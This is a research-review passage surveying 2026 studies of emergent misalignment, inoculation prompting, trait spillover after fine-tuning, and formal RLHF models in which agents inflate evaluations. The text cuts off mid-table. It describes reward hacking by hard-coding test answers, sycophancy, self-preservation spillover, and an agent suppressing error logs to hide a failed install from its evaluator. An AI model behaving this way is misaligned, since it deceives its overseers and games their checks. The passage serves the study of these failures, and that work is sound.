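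Askin and colleagues also found a steering direction in this network. Adding it to the aligned version reduced first-variant answers from 96% to 23% across all tasks and domains, while subtracting it from the fine-tuned version raised those answers only from 55% to 64%. So a direction that causes a behavior in many domains is not, by itself, evidence of a persona. This weakens the case for interpreting Nadaf's directions as evidence of one.

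To test the effect of pretraining, they built a second world with more domains and tasks and pretrained four networks on mixtures ranging from 32.5% to 100% second-variant examples. All four then received the same training toward first variants and the same narrow fine-tuning.

The pretraining mixture made little difference on the easiest task, which was to repeat the last or the first step. Outside the fine-tuned combination of task and domain, all four networks gave second-variant answers at an average rate between 15% and 18%. On the hardest task, which was to repeat every step that belongs to one of two hidden groups, this rate rose from about 7% to 15% as the share of second variants in pretraining increased. As a percentage of the rate within the fine-tuned combination, it rose from 20% to 37%.

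These are rates after fine-tuning, not increases, so networks that saw more second variants in pretraining might have started with higher rates. But a higher starting rate should have shown up in both the easy and hard experiments, because they started from the same four networks and averaged over almost the same combinations. The larger weakness is that there was only one network for each mixture.

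A simple Bayesian model doesn't predict this pattern. If pretraining sets a prior for second variants and later training leaves differences in that prior intact, going from 32.5% to 77.5% multiplies the odds by about seven whatever the task, so the spread should increase for the easy task too. Askin and colleagues suggest instead that, for hard tasks, the network needs the second variant in pretraining to form the representations that let a later change spread. For an easy task, it may form them without it.

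### Where the predictions differ

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that four models fine-tuned on insecure code gave more harmful answers to prompts that were closer to the training data in the original model's activations. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged about −0.75. When a system prompt told the models to be evil, the correlation averaged −0.08. If fine-tuning switches on a general evil persona, fine-tuned models should misbehave on roughly the same prompts as models given the evil system prompt.

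Li and colleagues conclude that a general evil persona doesn't capture the whole effect, but the results behind their average differ widely between models. The correlation was −0.66 with the evil prompt and −0.65 after fine-tuning in Olmo-3.1-32B, but +0.69 and −0.84 in Gemma-3-27B. The correlations compare averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, which makes the relationship look stronger than it is for single prompts. In the mixture formula, a persona's weight can depend on the message, so an effect of distance conflicts only with a persona that has the same weight for every message.

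Their experiment on misalignment directions is harder for the inference account to explain. If bad medical advice and insecure code are both evidence of the same malicious author, training on either should change the network in similar ways. In Olmo, the directions from models trained on bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, but the directions from bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction increased them to 15.3%.

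Nadaf found that three fine-tuned models had changed in nearly the same direction, but all three had learned from bad advice, so their shared format may account for much of the agreement. Li and colleagues rewrote some of the advice as code with the same content, and the code versions caused much less misalignment. In the toy model, changing the format changes which features the training and test prompts share, so we would expect less spread. The inference account can also explain the result if it treats a reckless adviser and a careless programmer as different characters, but then it has to specify in advance which datasets imply which character.

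The original control with teaching requests doesn't separate the accounts either. In the toy, the request is a third feature with strength c, which is absent from the test questions. The share that spreads becomes

a² / (a² + b² + c²).

With a = 2, b = 1 and c = 4, it falls from 0.8 to about 0.19. The third feature accounts for most of the change, and it makes no difference whether the request excuses the insecure code.

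A better control would therefore be to add a remark to every request in the insecure-code training data that is as distinctive as the teaching purpose but irrelevant, such as a comment about the weather. The remark doesn't justify writing insecure code, so under the inference account the model should become about as broadly misaligned as it did without it, whereas the toy model predicts a large drop in misalignment.

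## Can a formal model predict which inoculation prompts will work?

The teaching request in the insecure-code control resembles inoculation prompting. In this technique, developers deliberately add an instruction during fine-tuning that asks for an unwanted trait, so that the trait is weaker when the instruction is absent. The usual verbal theory is that the instruction explains away the bad behavior. Researchers have turned this idea into formulas, which should let us predict which instructions will work.

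### Asking for the unwanted behavior

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B on Python problems that each came with one visible test. Every training solution was a reward hack, meaning it got credit without doing the task, in this case by hard-coding the value the test expected. To inoculate the model, they added an instruction to each problem, such as to write code that works only on the given test, and left the solutions unchanged. They then removed the instruction and checked the model's new solutions against the visible test and two hidden ones.

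The inoculated models wrote more correct solutions and fewer hacks than models fine-tuned without the instruction. With two of the four instructions, they solved more problems than the original model, although every training example was a hack. Wichers and colleagues think the models still learned code syntax and instruction following from the hacks. Unrelated instructions, such as one against writing C#, worked much worse.

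In another paper with the main title *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tried to teach a model only one of two traits that always occurred together in its training data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on math problems whose answers were all in Spanish and capital letters, then tested it with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant."

| System prompt during fine-tuning | Answers in capitalized English | Answers in ordinary Spanish |
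|---|---|---|
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 1% | 3% |
| "You always respond in Spanish." | 35% | 4% |
| "You always speak in all-caps." | 0% | 100% |

The model in the first row mostly learned both traits, so it rarely showed just one. Adding "Be concise." to the test prompt raised the 35% to 75%.

Tan and colleagues also used inoculation against emergent misalignment. When they added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples, GPT-4.1 showed almost no broad misalignment after fine-tuning on insecure code. The model still wrote insecure code without the instruction. The same sentence worked for a dataset in which the assistant only expresses odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

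### A score for each trait

In an appendix, Wichers and colleagues write T(M, C) for how strongly model M shows a trait in context C. Let M₀ be the original model, C₀ a neutral context and Cₛ the same context with instruction s added. They make two assumptions. One is that fine-tuning continues until the model fits the training signal as well as possible, so the trait reaches a level T* that doesn't depend on the instruction. The other is that the change in the neutral context is a constant fraction k of the change in the context with the instruction. Together these give

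trait after training, without the instruction = T(M₀, C₀) + k × [T* − T(M₀, Cₛ)].

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores 10 out of 100 for flattery and the training data score 70. Ordinary fine-tuning takes the model to 70. If an instruction already gets the original model to 50, training has to add only 20, and with k = 1 the model ends up at 30 without the instruction. If the instruction gets it to 70, training adds nothing and the model stays at 10. The threshold for full inoculation is therefore

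T(M₀, Cₛ) ≥ T*,

whatever the value of k, as long as it is positive. An instruction that gets the model to 75 should even lower its ordinary flattery to 5, which Wichers and colleagues call over-inoculation.

The same equation applies to the traits a developer wants, so a good instruction should elicit as little of them as possible. If k is 1, the model learns a wanted trait fully only if the instruction doesn't raise it. If k is lower, the instruction has to suppress the trait. For example, if k is 0.8 and the trait should rise from 20 to 80 after training, the instruction would have to lower it from 20 to 5 in the original model.

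This model lets a developer compare any number of instructions with one ordinary fine-tuning run. That run gives T*, and prompting the original model with each instruction gives T(M₀, Cₛ). The developer needs a value for k only to predict how much of the trait will remain.

### Elicitation before training and results after it

Wichers and colleagues tested whether the instructions that elicit more of the unwanted behavior from the original model also work better as inoculation.

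| Model and unwanted behavior | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Mixtral, hard-coding answers to tests | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2B, agreeing with a user's wrong answer | 0.57 |
| Qwen-2-7B, writing toxic replies to Reddit posts | 0.69 |
| Llama 3 8B, rating restaurants higher if a review mentions ambiance | 0.90 |

Squaring the correlations shows that elicitation accounts for between about a third and four fifths of the variation in how well the instructions work. Some of that variation is easy to predict because the comparisons include neutral and unrelated instructions. In the Gemma experiment, every instruction that elicited no extra agreement failed, but three that elicited a lot also worked poorly. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" was far more effective than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". The test is therefore better at ruling out bad instructions than at finding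 the best one.

The equation failed completely for Qwen-2-7B on the Python problems. None of the instructions got the original model to hack, so the equation predicted that none of them would help, but they did. Wichers and colleagues attribute the failure to the model's lack of training in following instructions. If it learned to follow them during fine-tuning, its earlier behavior was the wrong basis for the prediction. In Mixtral, putting an example of a hack in the prompt also elicited no hacking but worked well as inoculation.

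Wichers and colleagues checked the assumption that k is constant by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 mini on answers with two traits, such as playfulness and brevity, and measuring eight traits under four combinations of training data and instruction. Across the 32 comparisons, k was close to 1, though a little lower for large effects. This supports the assumption, but it isn't a held-out prediction, because calculating k requires the scores after inoculated training.

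The equation helped explain one failure in these experiments. Inoculating against brevity left playfulness almost intact, but inoculating against playfulness also stopped the model from learning empathy, the trait it was meant to learn. Playful answers tend to be empathetic, so the instruction that elicited playfulness had also elicited some empathy.

### Explaining away as subtraction

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, derive the effect from probabilities of answers. They start with training that rewards good answers but penalizes the model for moving away from its original behavior. The best possible result is

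π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β),

where π₀ is the original model's probability of answer y to message x, r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. We can also work backwards from the result to the reward. If the training data contain answer y with probability q(y | x), the reward that would produce this result is, apart from a constant,

r = β log [q(y | x) / π₀(y | x, C₀)].

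With the instruction in the prompt, π₀(y | x, Cₛ) replaces π₀(y | x, C₀), and the reward becomes

r − βA, where A = log π₀(y | x, Cₛ) − log π₀(y | x, C₀).

A measures how much more probable the instruction already makes the answer, and this part drops out of what the model has to learn.

Suppose the unwanted answer has a probability of 0.01 normally, 0.6 under the instruction and 0.9 in the training data. Without the instruction, the model has to learn a log ratio of ln(0.9/0.01), or about 4.5. With it, the model has to learn only ln(0.9/0.6), or about 0.4, because the instruction accounts for the other 4.1. An irrelevant instruction would leave the probability at 0.01, so A would be zero and the model would still have to learn the full 4.5.

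The derivation only covers what the model has to learn while the instruction is present. To predict its behavior without the instruction, we also need an assumption about how the change carries over. If the change in log odds carries over completely, the probability of the unwanted answer without the instruction rises from 1% to about 6%. If we put the probabilities into the trait-score equation with k = 1, the same probability rises to 31% (0.01 + 0.9 − 0.6). Wichers and colleagues acknowledge that k depends on the scale. An experimenter could test which scale predicts better, since 6% and 31% are easy to tell apart.

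Bhalla and colleagues tested only the direction of the effect. They rewrote 5% of the training data for Llama-3.1-8B to teach it traits such as overconfidence or a habit of mentioning goblins, and inoculation substantially reduced these traits. They warn that their formula treats concepts as independent, which often isn't true. In other experiments, targeting one formatting habit often changed related habits.

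### Contexts that bring the trait back

If an instruction elicits the full trait, both formulas imply that there is nothing left to learn, so training shouldn't change the model in any context. But Tan and colleagues found that their inoculated models trained on insecure code became misaligned again under the system prompt "You are evil" and, to some extent, even under "You write secure code".

To inoculate models against identifying as Hitler, Dubiński and colleagues used an instruction to answer personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might. None of the models identified as Hitler without a system prompt, but they did 90% of the time when given the instruction. Some other prompts didn't bring back the identity but clearly increased misaligned answers.

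The meaning of the inoculation instruction doesn't fully determine which prompts bring out the misalignment at test time. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), the inoculation prompts contained an invented word that stood for something like a quarantine. Mentioning a quarantine at test time raised the misalignment score from 0.21 to 0.51 on questions like those in training and from 0.17 to 0.37 on others. Prompts that negated the original instruction often still brought out the misalignment, although the results varied widely between training runs.

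*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts bring back more of the trait when their activations are closer to those of the inoculation prompt, and that activation similarity predicts this effect better than text similarity does. A modeler could therefore replace the constant k with a function of the similarity between two contexts. The function would also have to allow for some learning when the instruction already elicits the full trait.

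Developers can also limit the leakage by changing which examples get the instruction. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) compares giving the instruction to all examples with giving some of them a neutral prompt instead. On average over six experiments, the neutral prompt reduced leakage and preserved more of the wanted trait, and using a variety of neutral prompts reduced leakage further. But a single neutral prompt increased leakage in an experiment on poetic style.

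A constant k also doesn't explain side effects well. In GPT-4.1, inoculating against Spanish made the model worse at learning to write in capitals, and Tan and colleagues couldn't explain why. An instruction to speak Spanish presumably doesn't elicit capitals, so with k = 1 there should be no loss. A lower k would explain the loss, but then inoculating against capitals should also weaken Spanish, and models inoculated against capitals still spoke Spanish. We would need a different k for each trait, which would make the equation much easier to fit to any result.

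### Inferred malice or less to learn?

Tan and colleagues offer two explanations for why inoculation works. One is that the model detects malicious intent in the training data, and the instruction explains it away. The other is that the instruction makes the data less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general.

Their experiments include something close to the control with an irrelevant remark. A system prompt saying that the model's code often has a subtle error prevented most of the emergent misalignment. A very similar prompt saying only that users often ask for code did not, and neither did a meaningless string of characters. This counts against the idea that any distinctive addition to the training prompts would keep the misalignment from spreading.

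It doesn't count against reduced training pressure, because the irrelevant prompts presumably didn't make insecure code more likely. The linear toy model with shared, domain and request features even leads to the trait-score equation. Suppose an instruction has feature strength c and already elicits an amount B of the behavior. Training has to add 1 − B, and the fraction of this that remains without the instruction is

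k = (a² + b²) / (a² + b² + c²).

A network that doesn't represent an author can therefore follow the same equation. The values of k near 1 in GPT-4.1 mini would mean that c is small, so most of the benefit comes from B, the behavior the instruction already elicits.

Some results fit poorly with an account based on intentions. Calling the assistant "malicious" during training brought emergent misalignment close to zero, whereas calling it "evil" was much less effective. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on lists of numbers written by a copy of the model that they had told to love owls. The share of answers naming the owl as its favorite animal rose from about 10% to 25%. An instruction to hate owls prevented the increase, but an instruction to love birds didn't. If inoculation worked by explaining a preference, the instruction to love birds should have worked better.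 Tan and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to give more weight to the word "owl" itself.

An experimenter could separate the two accounts by comparing two additions to the prompt that raise the log probability of the insecure code equally, such as the teaching request, which gives a reason for writing it, and a few earlier samples of insecure code, which don't. Both should prevent misalignment equally well if inoculation only reduces training pressure, but the samples should help much less if the model infers intent. Wichers and colleagues put an example of a hack in the prompt without giving a reason for hacking, and it was among their best inoculation prompts. That favors the pressure account, although they measured hacking on the same kind of task rather than broad misalignment.

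## How accurately can the spread of a trained trait be predicted?

The trait-score equation and the linear toy model each include a constant for how much of a trained change carries over to other contexts, but neither gives its value for a real network. In 2026, several groups measured this spread over hundreds of training runs. Their formulas are data models rather than explanations, but matching them is a harder test for a theory of fine-tuning than predicting that misalignment will rise.

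### A line between two rates

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to be either unsafe or sycophantic. They used dangerous advice on medicine or extreme sports to train the unsafe models, and answers that endorsed users' mistaken beliefs about law or medicine to train the sycophantic ones. Another language model then judged how often each fine-tuned model showed the trait in its training domain and in others, such as cooking or home repair. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, ranged from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻², so some models barely changed and others changed a great deal.

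To compare the rates in two domains, they used the probit transform. It replaces a percentage with the point on a standard bell curve that has that percentage of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Like log odds, probits stretch out differences near 0% and 100%. For each pair of domains, the results lay close to a straight line:

probit of the rate elsewhere = α + β × probit of the rate in the training domain.

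With an invented slope β of 0.5 and intercept α of −0.5, the line gives these rates:

| Rate in the training domain | Its probit | Probit elsewhere | Rate elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | −1 | −1 | 16% |
| 50% | 0 | −0.5 | 31% |
| 84% | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 97.7% | 2 | 0.5 | 69% |

As the trait approaches 100% in the training domain, each additional point there comes with a larger increase elsewhere. Going from 50% to 84% in the training domain adds 19 points elsewhere, and going from 84% to 97.7% adds another 19.

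When Mukherjee and colleagues pooled the runs from all five models, the line accounted for at least 90% of the variation in each of the 14 domain pairs in their main analysis. That figure somewhat overstates how well the line fits, because almost any two measures that rise with training will correlate strongly over such a wide range of learning rates.

In a more informative held-out test, they fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the fifth from its rates in the training domain. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, 0 means they are no better than always guessing the fifth model's average, and a negative value means they are worse. The median R² was 0.67 for unsafe behavior and 0.94 for sycophancy. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both traits.

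Seven of the 50 tests on unsafe behavior had a negative R². The lowest was −6.81, for OLMo-3-7B trained on extreme sports and tested on cooking. The error was only 14 points, but OLMo's cooking rates hardly varied, so guessing their average would have been much more accurate. OLMo also had a slope of 0.16 from extreme sports to medicine, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other four models. The formula provides no way to tell in advance which models will be exceptions.

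These are held-out predictions, but each one requires fine-tuning the new model, measuring its behavior in the training domain, and already having a line from other models for that pair of domains. The line can't forecast behavior in a domain nobody has tested.

### What a mechanism would have to reproduce

The linear toy model can produce this line if we add thresholds. Suppose that training pushes the model toward the trait by an amount s in the training domain and by cs elsewhere, where c is a fixed fraction. Suppose also that a response shows the trait when the push exceeds a threshold, and that the thresholds follow a bell curve in each domain, with averages μ₁ and μ₂ and spreads σ₁ and σ₂. The probits of the two rates are then

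(s − μ₁) / σ₁ in the training domain and (cs − μ₂) / σ₂ elsewhere.

Eliminating s leaves a straight line with slope cσ₁/σ₂ and intercept (cμ₁ − μ₂)/σ₂.

In this version, the learning rate and the length of training only change s, so they move a model along the line without changing the slope. Mukherjee and colleagues found roughly this pattern. They also restrained fine-tuning in Qwen2.5-14B with weight decay, which keeps weights small, and low-rank updates, which limit how the weights can change. Across the settings they tried, the slope for any one pair of domains varied by at most 0.13. These methods reduced the spread mostly by making the model learn less.

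A mixture of fixed personas predicts a curve on probit axes instead of a straight line. Suppose an unsafe persona always gives bad advice in the training domain and does so half the time elsewhere, while the ordinary persona never does. If training changes only the personas' weights, the rate of bad advice elsewhere is always half the rate in the training domain. Training-domain rates of 50%, 84% and 97.7% would give rates of 25%, 42% and 49% elsewhere. The curve flattens because the rate elsewhere can never exceed 50%. Mukherjee and colleagues report only straight-line fits, so it isn't clear how much worse the curve would fit, but testing it on their data could settle this.

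The line isn't specific to personas. They took the idea from a 2021 study of classifiers, which found a similar line relating accuracy on familiar data to accuracy on unfamiliar data. They also found similar lines when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on a reading-comprehension task. So a persona theory gains little support from reproducing the line unless it also explains the slopes.

The slope for unsafe behavior depends on which layers the training changes. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the first three layers on medical advice, the slope for home repair was 0.63, compared with 0.37 when they trained only the last three. Training the last three layers gave the lower slope in all ten domain pairs and in 48 of 50 comparisons within a single model. Because the intercepts can differ too, they also compared runs whose rates of unsafe answers in the training domain were within two points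 of each other. In these comparisons, the rate in other domains was lower with training on the last layers than on the first, by a median of 2 points overall but 28 points when both models gave unsafe answers at least half the time in the training domain.

In the toy model, this would mean the late layers have weaker shared features, which is a reasonable guess. But for sycophancy the choice of layers made almost no difference, and models were about as sycophantic in new domains as in the one they were trained on. Activation steering didn't match the pattern either, since it produced the most unsafe answers at the middle layers and its slope had no consistent relation to depth. Anyone who places the persona in the middle layers therefore has to explain why training the earliest ones spreads it furthest. The reading task showed the same decline from early to late layers, so the explanation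 may not involve personas.

### From one trait to another

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, studied how raising one trait changes others. They used 24 traits, including narcissism, cooperation and self-preservation, and three models: Qwen3.5-9B, its pretrained version and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They raised each trait by giving an instruction, putting eight examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 examples or using reinforcement learning with the trait as the reward, though they did not use every method on every model. A language model scored all the traits before and after. Changes in the untargeted traits, called spillover, were typically about a quarter as large as the change in the targeted one.

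Some of the spillover was unexpected. Fine-tuning for cooperation made the models more likely to help with harmful requests, and fine-tuning them to claim sentience made them more likely to favor self-preservation.

They then tested several ways of predicting the spillover from fine-tuning. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a method ranked all the effects correctly.

| Basis of the prediction | Rank correlation with the measured spillover |
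|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the other two models on the same data | 0.71 |
| Instructing the same model to show the trait | 0.58 |
| Average spillover from the other trained traits | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning for the trait | 0.42 |
| Best forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on neutral data | 0.34 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's own forecast | 0.24 |
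| The effect in the reverse direction | 0.18 |

Averaging the spillover from other traits predicted a trait's spillover as well as giving an instruction did, even though the average uses no information about which trait the model learned. Hunter and colleagues call this general shift "drift", which is separate from the persona drift that can occur during a conversation. A theory of spillover therefore has to exceed a correlation of 0.58 to show that it captures anything specific to the trained trait.

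In Qwen3.5-9B, the drift was toward the pretrained version of the model. Across the 24 traits, it correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the two versions, or 0.72 after adjusting for each trait's starting level. Narrow fine-tuning apparently undid part of the training that had made the model an assistant. Bayesian updating of persona weights doesn't predict this, because examples that any persona might have written shouldn't erase earlier evidence.

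Imitation may account for some of the drift. Another language model generated most of the training answers, and in an earlier experiment Llama-3.1-8B moved toward the model that had generated its neutral training data. The correlation was 0.90 when that model was Qwen3-8B but 0.38, no better than chance, when it was Nemotron.

Claude's forecasts are a rough test of verbal theories. Hunter and colleagues gave Claude descriptions of the experiment and a theory to reason from, such as the persona selection model or the idea that traits are directions in activation space. No theory led to clearly better forecasts than telling Claude to use any method. Claude may have applied the theories badly, but we would also expect this result if the theories leave the important quantities unstated.

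Correlations between human personality traits predicted the spread no better. In people, narcissism correlates with low honesty and humility. Fine-tuning the models for honesty and humility reduced narcissism about as much as predicted, but fine-tuning them for narcissism left honesty and humility almost unchanged. Human correlations can't represent this asymmetry, because a correlation is the same in both directions.

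Hunter and colleagues regard the persona selection model as directionally correct, since the traits formed clusters that partly resemble human ones, but far from complete. In particular, it doesn't explain why instructions and fine-tuning have different side effects. If both select the same persona, their side effects should be the same, but the correlation between them was only 0.58.

### Why one study finds order and the other difficulty

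The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Mukherjee and colleagues predict a new model's results from a line fitted to other models with the same training domain. Hunter and colleagues had the most success when they copied the results of other models fine-tuned on the same data. Both methods work because they draw on results from nearly identical experiments.

The three models in the spillover study also learned from the same training examples, so any quirk in the 50 answers for a trait could have affected them all in the same way. Fine-tuning one model on newly written answers for the same traits would show how much of the 0.71 comes from the traits themselves.

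Much of the remaining difference comes from what each study varied. The probit line mainly describes how two rates rise together as a model learns more. Hunter and colleagues trained each model once per trait, at a roughly constant strength, so their predictions had to distinguish one trait from another. Their traits were also less closely related. Dangerous cooking advice has a lot in common with dangerous medical advice, but it is hard to guess how cooperation relates to compliance with harmful requests.

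Fitting a line to every ordered pair of the 24 traits in the spillover study would require 552 lines with two parameters each. A useful mechanism would let us calculate the slopes from a few quantities we can measure in advance.

### Predictors available before training

One such quantity is the similarity between a test prompt and the training data. Li and colleagues found that prompts closer to the training data in the original model's activations tended to draw more harmful answers after fine-tuning, and that this link extended beyond insecure code. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, including three kinds of bad advice, the rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73. Before fine-tuning it was −0.07, so distance doesn't simply identify prompts that already drew harmful answers.

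The toy model gives a reason to expect this, because prompts with similar activations probably share features through which a change can spread. A persona whose weight depends on the message could also produce the same pattern.

The correlation of −0.73 probably overstates how well the spread can be forecast. It averages over groups of prompts and uses the layer that worked best for each model, which can't be known in advance, although many other layers also gave negative correlations. For the three sets of bad advice, but not for the insecure code, the closer prompts were also more open-ended and so left more room for a harmful answer.

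Distance also failed to predict the effect of small changes in wording. Li and colleagues added a few random tokens to the eight standard questions for emergent misalignment. Depending on which tokens they added, the average harm score for the same question varied by 52 to 74 points out of 100 in the four models they examined. Distance had almost no correlation with this variation. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's harm scores on other prompts did better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75, but fitting it requires the fine-tuned model, so it can't be used to make predictions before training.

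Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to predict harmlessness scores after fine-tuning for individual questions. They recorded each question's activations before fine-tuning, measured their strength along 150 random directions and fitted a regression to the scores. On questions left out of the fit, the regression accounted for 20 to 50% of the variation. This is a better guide to how well a single question's score can be predicted than a correlation between group averages.

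However, the regression also has to learn from the fine-tuned model's answers to other questions, so it can fill gaps in a test of that model but can't replace the test. Zhang and colleagues point out that the original activations can't be the whole explanation, because models fine-tuned on different data misbehave on different questions.

They also tried to teach a model the bad advice without making it broadly misaligned. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. None produced a model that learned the advice equally well but stayed noticeably better aligned elsewhere. This agrees with the probit line, where such training choices move a model along the line but not off it.

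### Is the measured effect stable enough to model?

All these studies rely on a language model to judge what counts as bad behavior, and the results depend heavily on the grading criteria. Mukherjee and colleagues graded 547,156 responses by their own criteria, which cover any potentially dangerous advice, and again by the criteria of the original insecure-code experiment. They classed 25.4% of responses as unsafe under their own criteria and 4.3% under the original ones. Nearly all the responses on which the two gradings disagreed were unsafe only under the broader criteria.

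The slope from medical advice to home repair was much more stable, at 0.56 to 0.70 across three grading methods. The threshold model can explain this because a stricter judge raises the average threshold in both domains, which changes the intercept but not the slope. A formal model of fine-tuning therefore has a better chance of predicting how two rates vary together than of predicting either rate.

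Differences in the training data can also create an effect that a modeler might mistake for a mechanism. *An Emergent Mirage* alternated training on risky and safe financial advice. About 40 safe examples removed most of the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice didn't bring it back, so the safe advice appeared to have made the model immune to the risky advice.

The safe answers turned out to be much longer than the risky ones. With answers of matched length, the model became misaligned again in the second risky phase. An equation for the first result would have needed a term for lasting immunity, which was only an artifact of answer length. The length difference can't explain the initial misalignment, which appeared before the model had seen any safe advice.

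A single misalignment rate can hide large differences between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested them for eight behaviors, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They removed test items from the same domain as the training data. For each behavior, they report the increase as a share of the largest increase possible:

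shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

A rise from 0% to 50% and a rise from 60% to 80% both give a shift of 0.5. This scaling makes behaviors with different starting rates comparable, but it also makes a modest rise in a common behavior look large. Deception increased in every model, from starting rates of 46 to 70%.

The misalignment rate on the eight standard questions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the average shift over all eight behaviors. It is therefore a fair measure of how much a model has changed, but not of which behaviors changed, and it left about 40% of the variation in the models' profiles unexplained. The eight models fine-tuned on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of zero on the standard questions, yet they showed a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. Pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates typically differed by 0.28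 on at least one behavior, four times the difference expected from the choice of test items alone.

A theory that explains the single rate could therefore be wrong about most of the behavior. If the inference account specifies what kind of bad character each dataset implies, it should predict both that rate and the profile of behaviors that increase.

The average shift ranged from 0.57 for Ministral-3-14B to almost exactly zero for Qwen3.8-27B. A model can score low because it learned little from the training data or because what it learned didn't spread. Domingues and colleagues suspect that their training method, which adjusted only some parts of each network, had less effect on Qwen3.8-27B because of its unusual design. Plotting each model's behavior in the training domain against its behavior elsewhere, as with the probit line, would help separate the two causes. Ministral-3-14B also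 lost almost 7 percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence.

Still, there is strong evidence that emergent misalignment is real. For 12 of the 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers, and the controls showed almost no shift on the same test items. Neither the test questions nor fine-tuning in general can explain that difference. *An Emergent Mirage*, the most skeptical of these studies, also reproduced the basic effect and says only that earlier work may have overestimated how robust it is.

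Emergent misalignment also occurs when people wrote the training data. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers to real chemistry questions from an online forum. Both sets caused some broad misalignment, and the downvoted answers caused more. Since even good answers can cause some misalignment, a formal model of the effect should have to predict how much more bad data increases each behavior than a matched control does.

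## When does training on human feedback reward deception, according to formal models?

Unlike harmful fine-tuning, RLHF can produce bad behavior without giving a network bad examples to imitate, because it reinforces whatever the raters prefer. The usual verbal theory is that a model trained on approval learns to look good. This theory doesn't specify when looking good differs from being good, or what the model does when they differ. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) turns it into a formal model that answers both questions, given the evaluator's beliefs about what she can't see.

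### What training maximizes when the evaluator sees only part

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Following it produces a sequence of events s, and the true return G(s) is the total reward the evaluator would give s if she saw everything. Under partial observability, she sees only an observation o(s), such as a log file. From this she forms a belief B(s′ | o), the probability she gives to each sequence s′ that might have happened. The return she expects is

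G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o(s)) × G(s′),

where the sum runs over all the possible sequences s′.

When the human evaluator compares two observations, the log odds that she prefers the first are proportional to the difference between their expected returns. She therefore chooses almost at random when the two look about equally good and almost always picks the better-looking one when the difference is large.

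Standard RLHF treats the evaluator's choices as judgments of what really happened. If each sequence always produces the same observation and the developers collect unlimited comparisons, the reward they learn is G_obs, apart from a constant. Training then maximizes J_obs, the average of G_obs under the policy, but the developers wanted to maximize J, the average of G. This can go wrong even if the evaluator knows exactly what she wants.

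Her mistake about a sequence can go in either direction:

overestimation = max(0, G_obs − G), underestimation = max(0, G − G_obs).

If a job worth 3 looks as if it is worth 5, the overestimation is 2 and the underestimation is zero. Lang and colleagues average each error over everything a policy does and use the averages to define two kinds of failure, both relative to a reference policy:

- *Deceptive inflation* means that average overestimation is higher than under the reference policy, and so is J_obs.
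- *Overjustification* means that average underestimation is lower than under the reference policy, and so is J.

They illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who has one hour a week with her advisor. If she spends the whole hour on the details of last week's work, her advisor is better informed, but the two of them have no time to plan what to do next.

### Why at least one of the two must occur

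According to the main theorem, if the policy that RLHF selects is worse than the truly best policy, and the truly best policy doesn't maximize J_obs, then the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof is short. For any sequence, at least one of the two errors is zero, so overestimation minus underestimation equals G_obs − G. Averaging over a policy gives

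average overestimation − average underestimation = J_obs − J.

The selected policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, so J_obs − J is larger for the selected policy. This difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, so the selected policy must have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. Suppose the best policy has a J of 4 and a J_obs of 3, while the selected one has a J of 2 and a J_obs of 5. The difference rises from −1 to 3, and changes in one or both errors must account for those four points.

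We can use the theorem to infer what must have happened if RLHF produced a worse policy, but not to predict when it will produce one, which depends on the evaluator's beliefs.

### What a silent log leads the evaluator to assume

In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent has installed a driver, which is worth 1, and can now try to install a second program. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The agent can stop, try with error messages switched on, or try with them suppressed. A hidden failure carries a further penalty r, because the evaluator dislikes concealment. The log always shows a success, so if it doesn't mention the second program, the agent either stopped or hid a failure.

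Let h be the probability the evaluator assigns to a hidden failure when the log is silent. With r = 1, she values a silent log at 1 − 6h. The table uses their formulas with illustrative values for h and the chance of success.

| Chance of success | h | Stopping looks worth | Trying openly looks worth | Trying with errors hidden looks worth | RLHF selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
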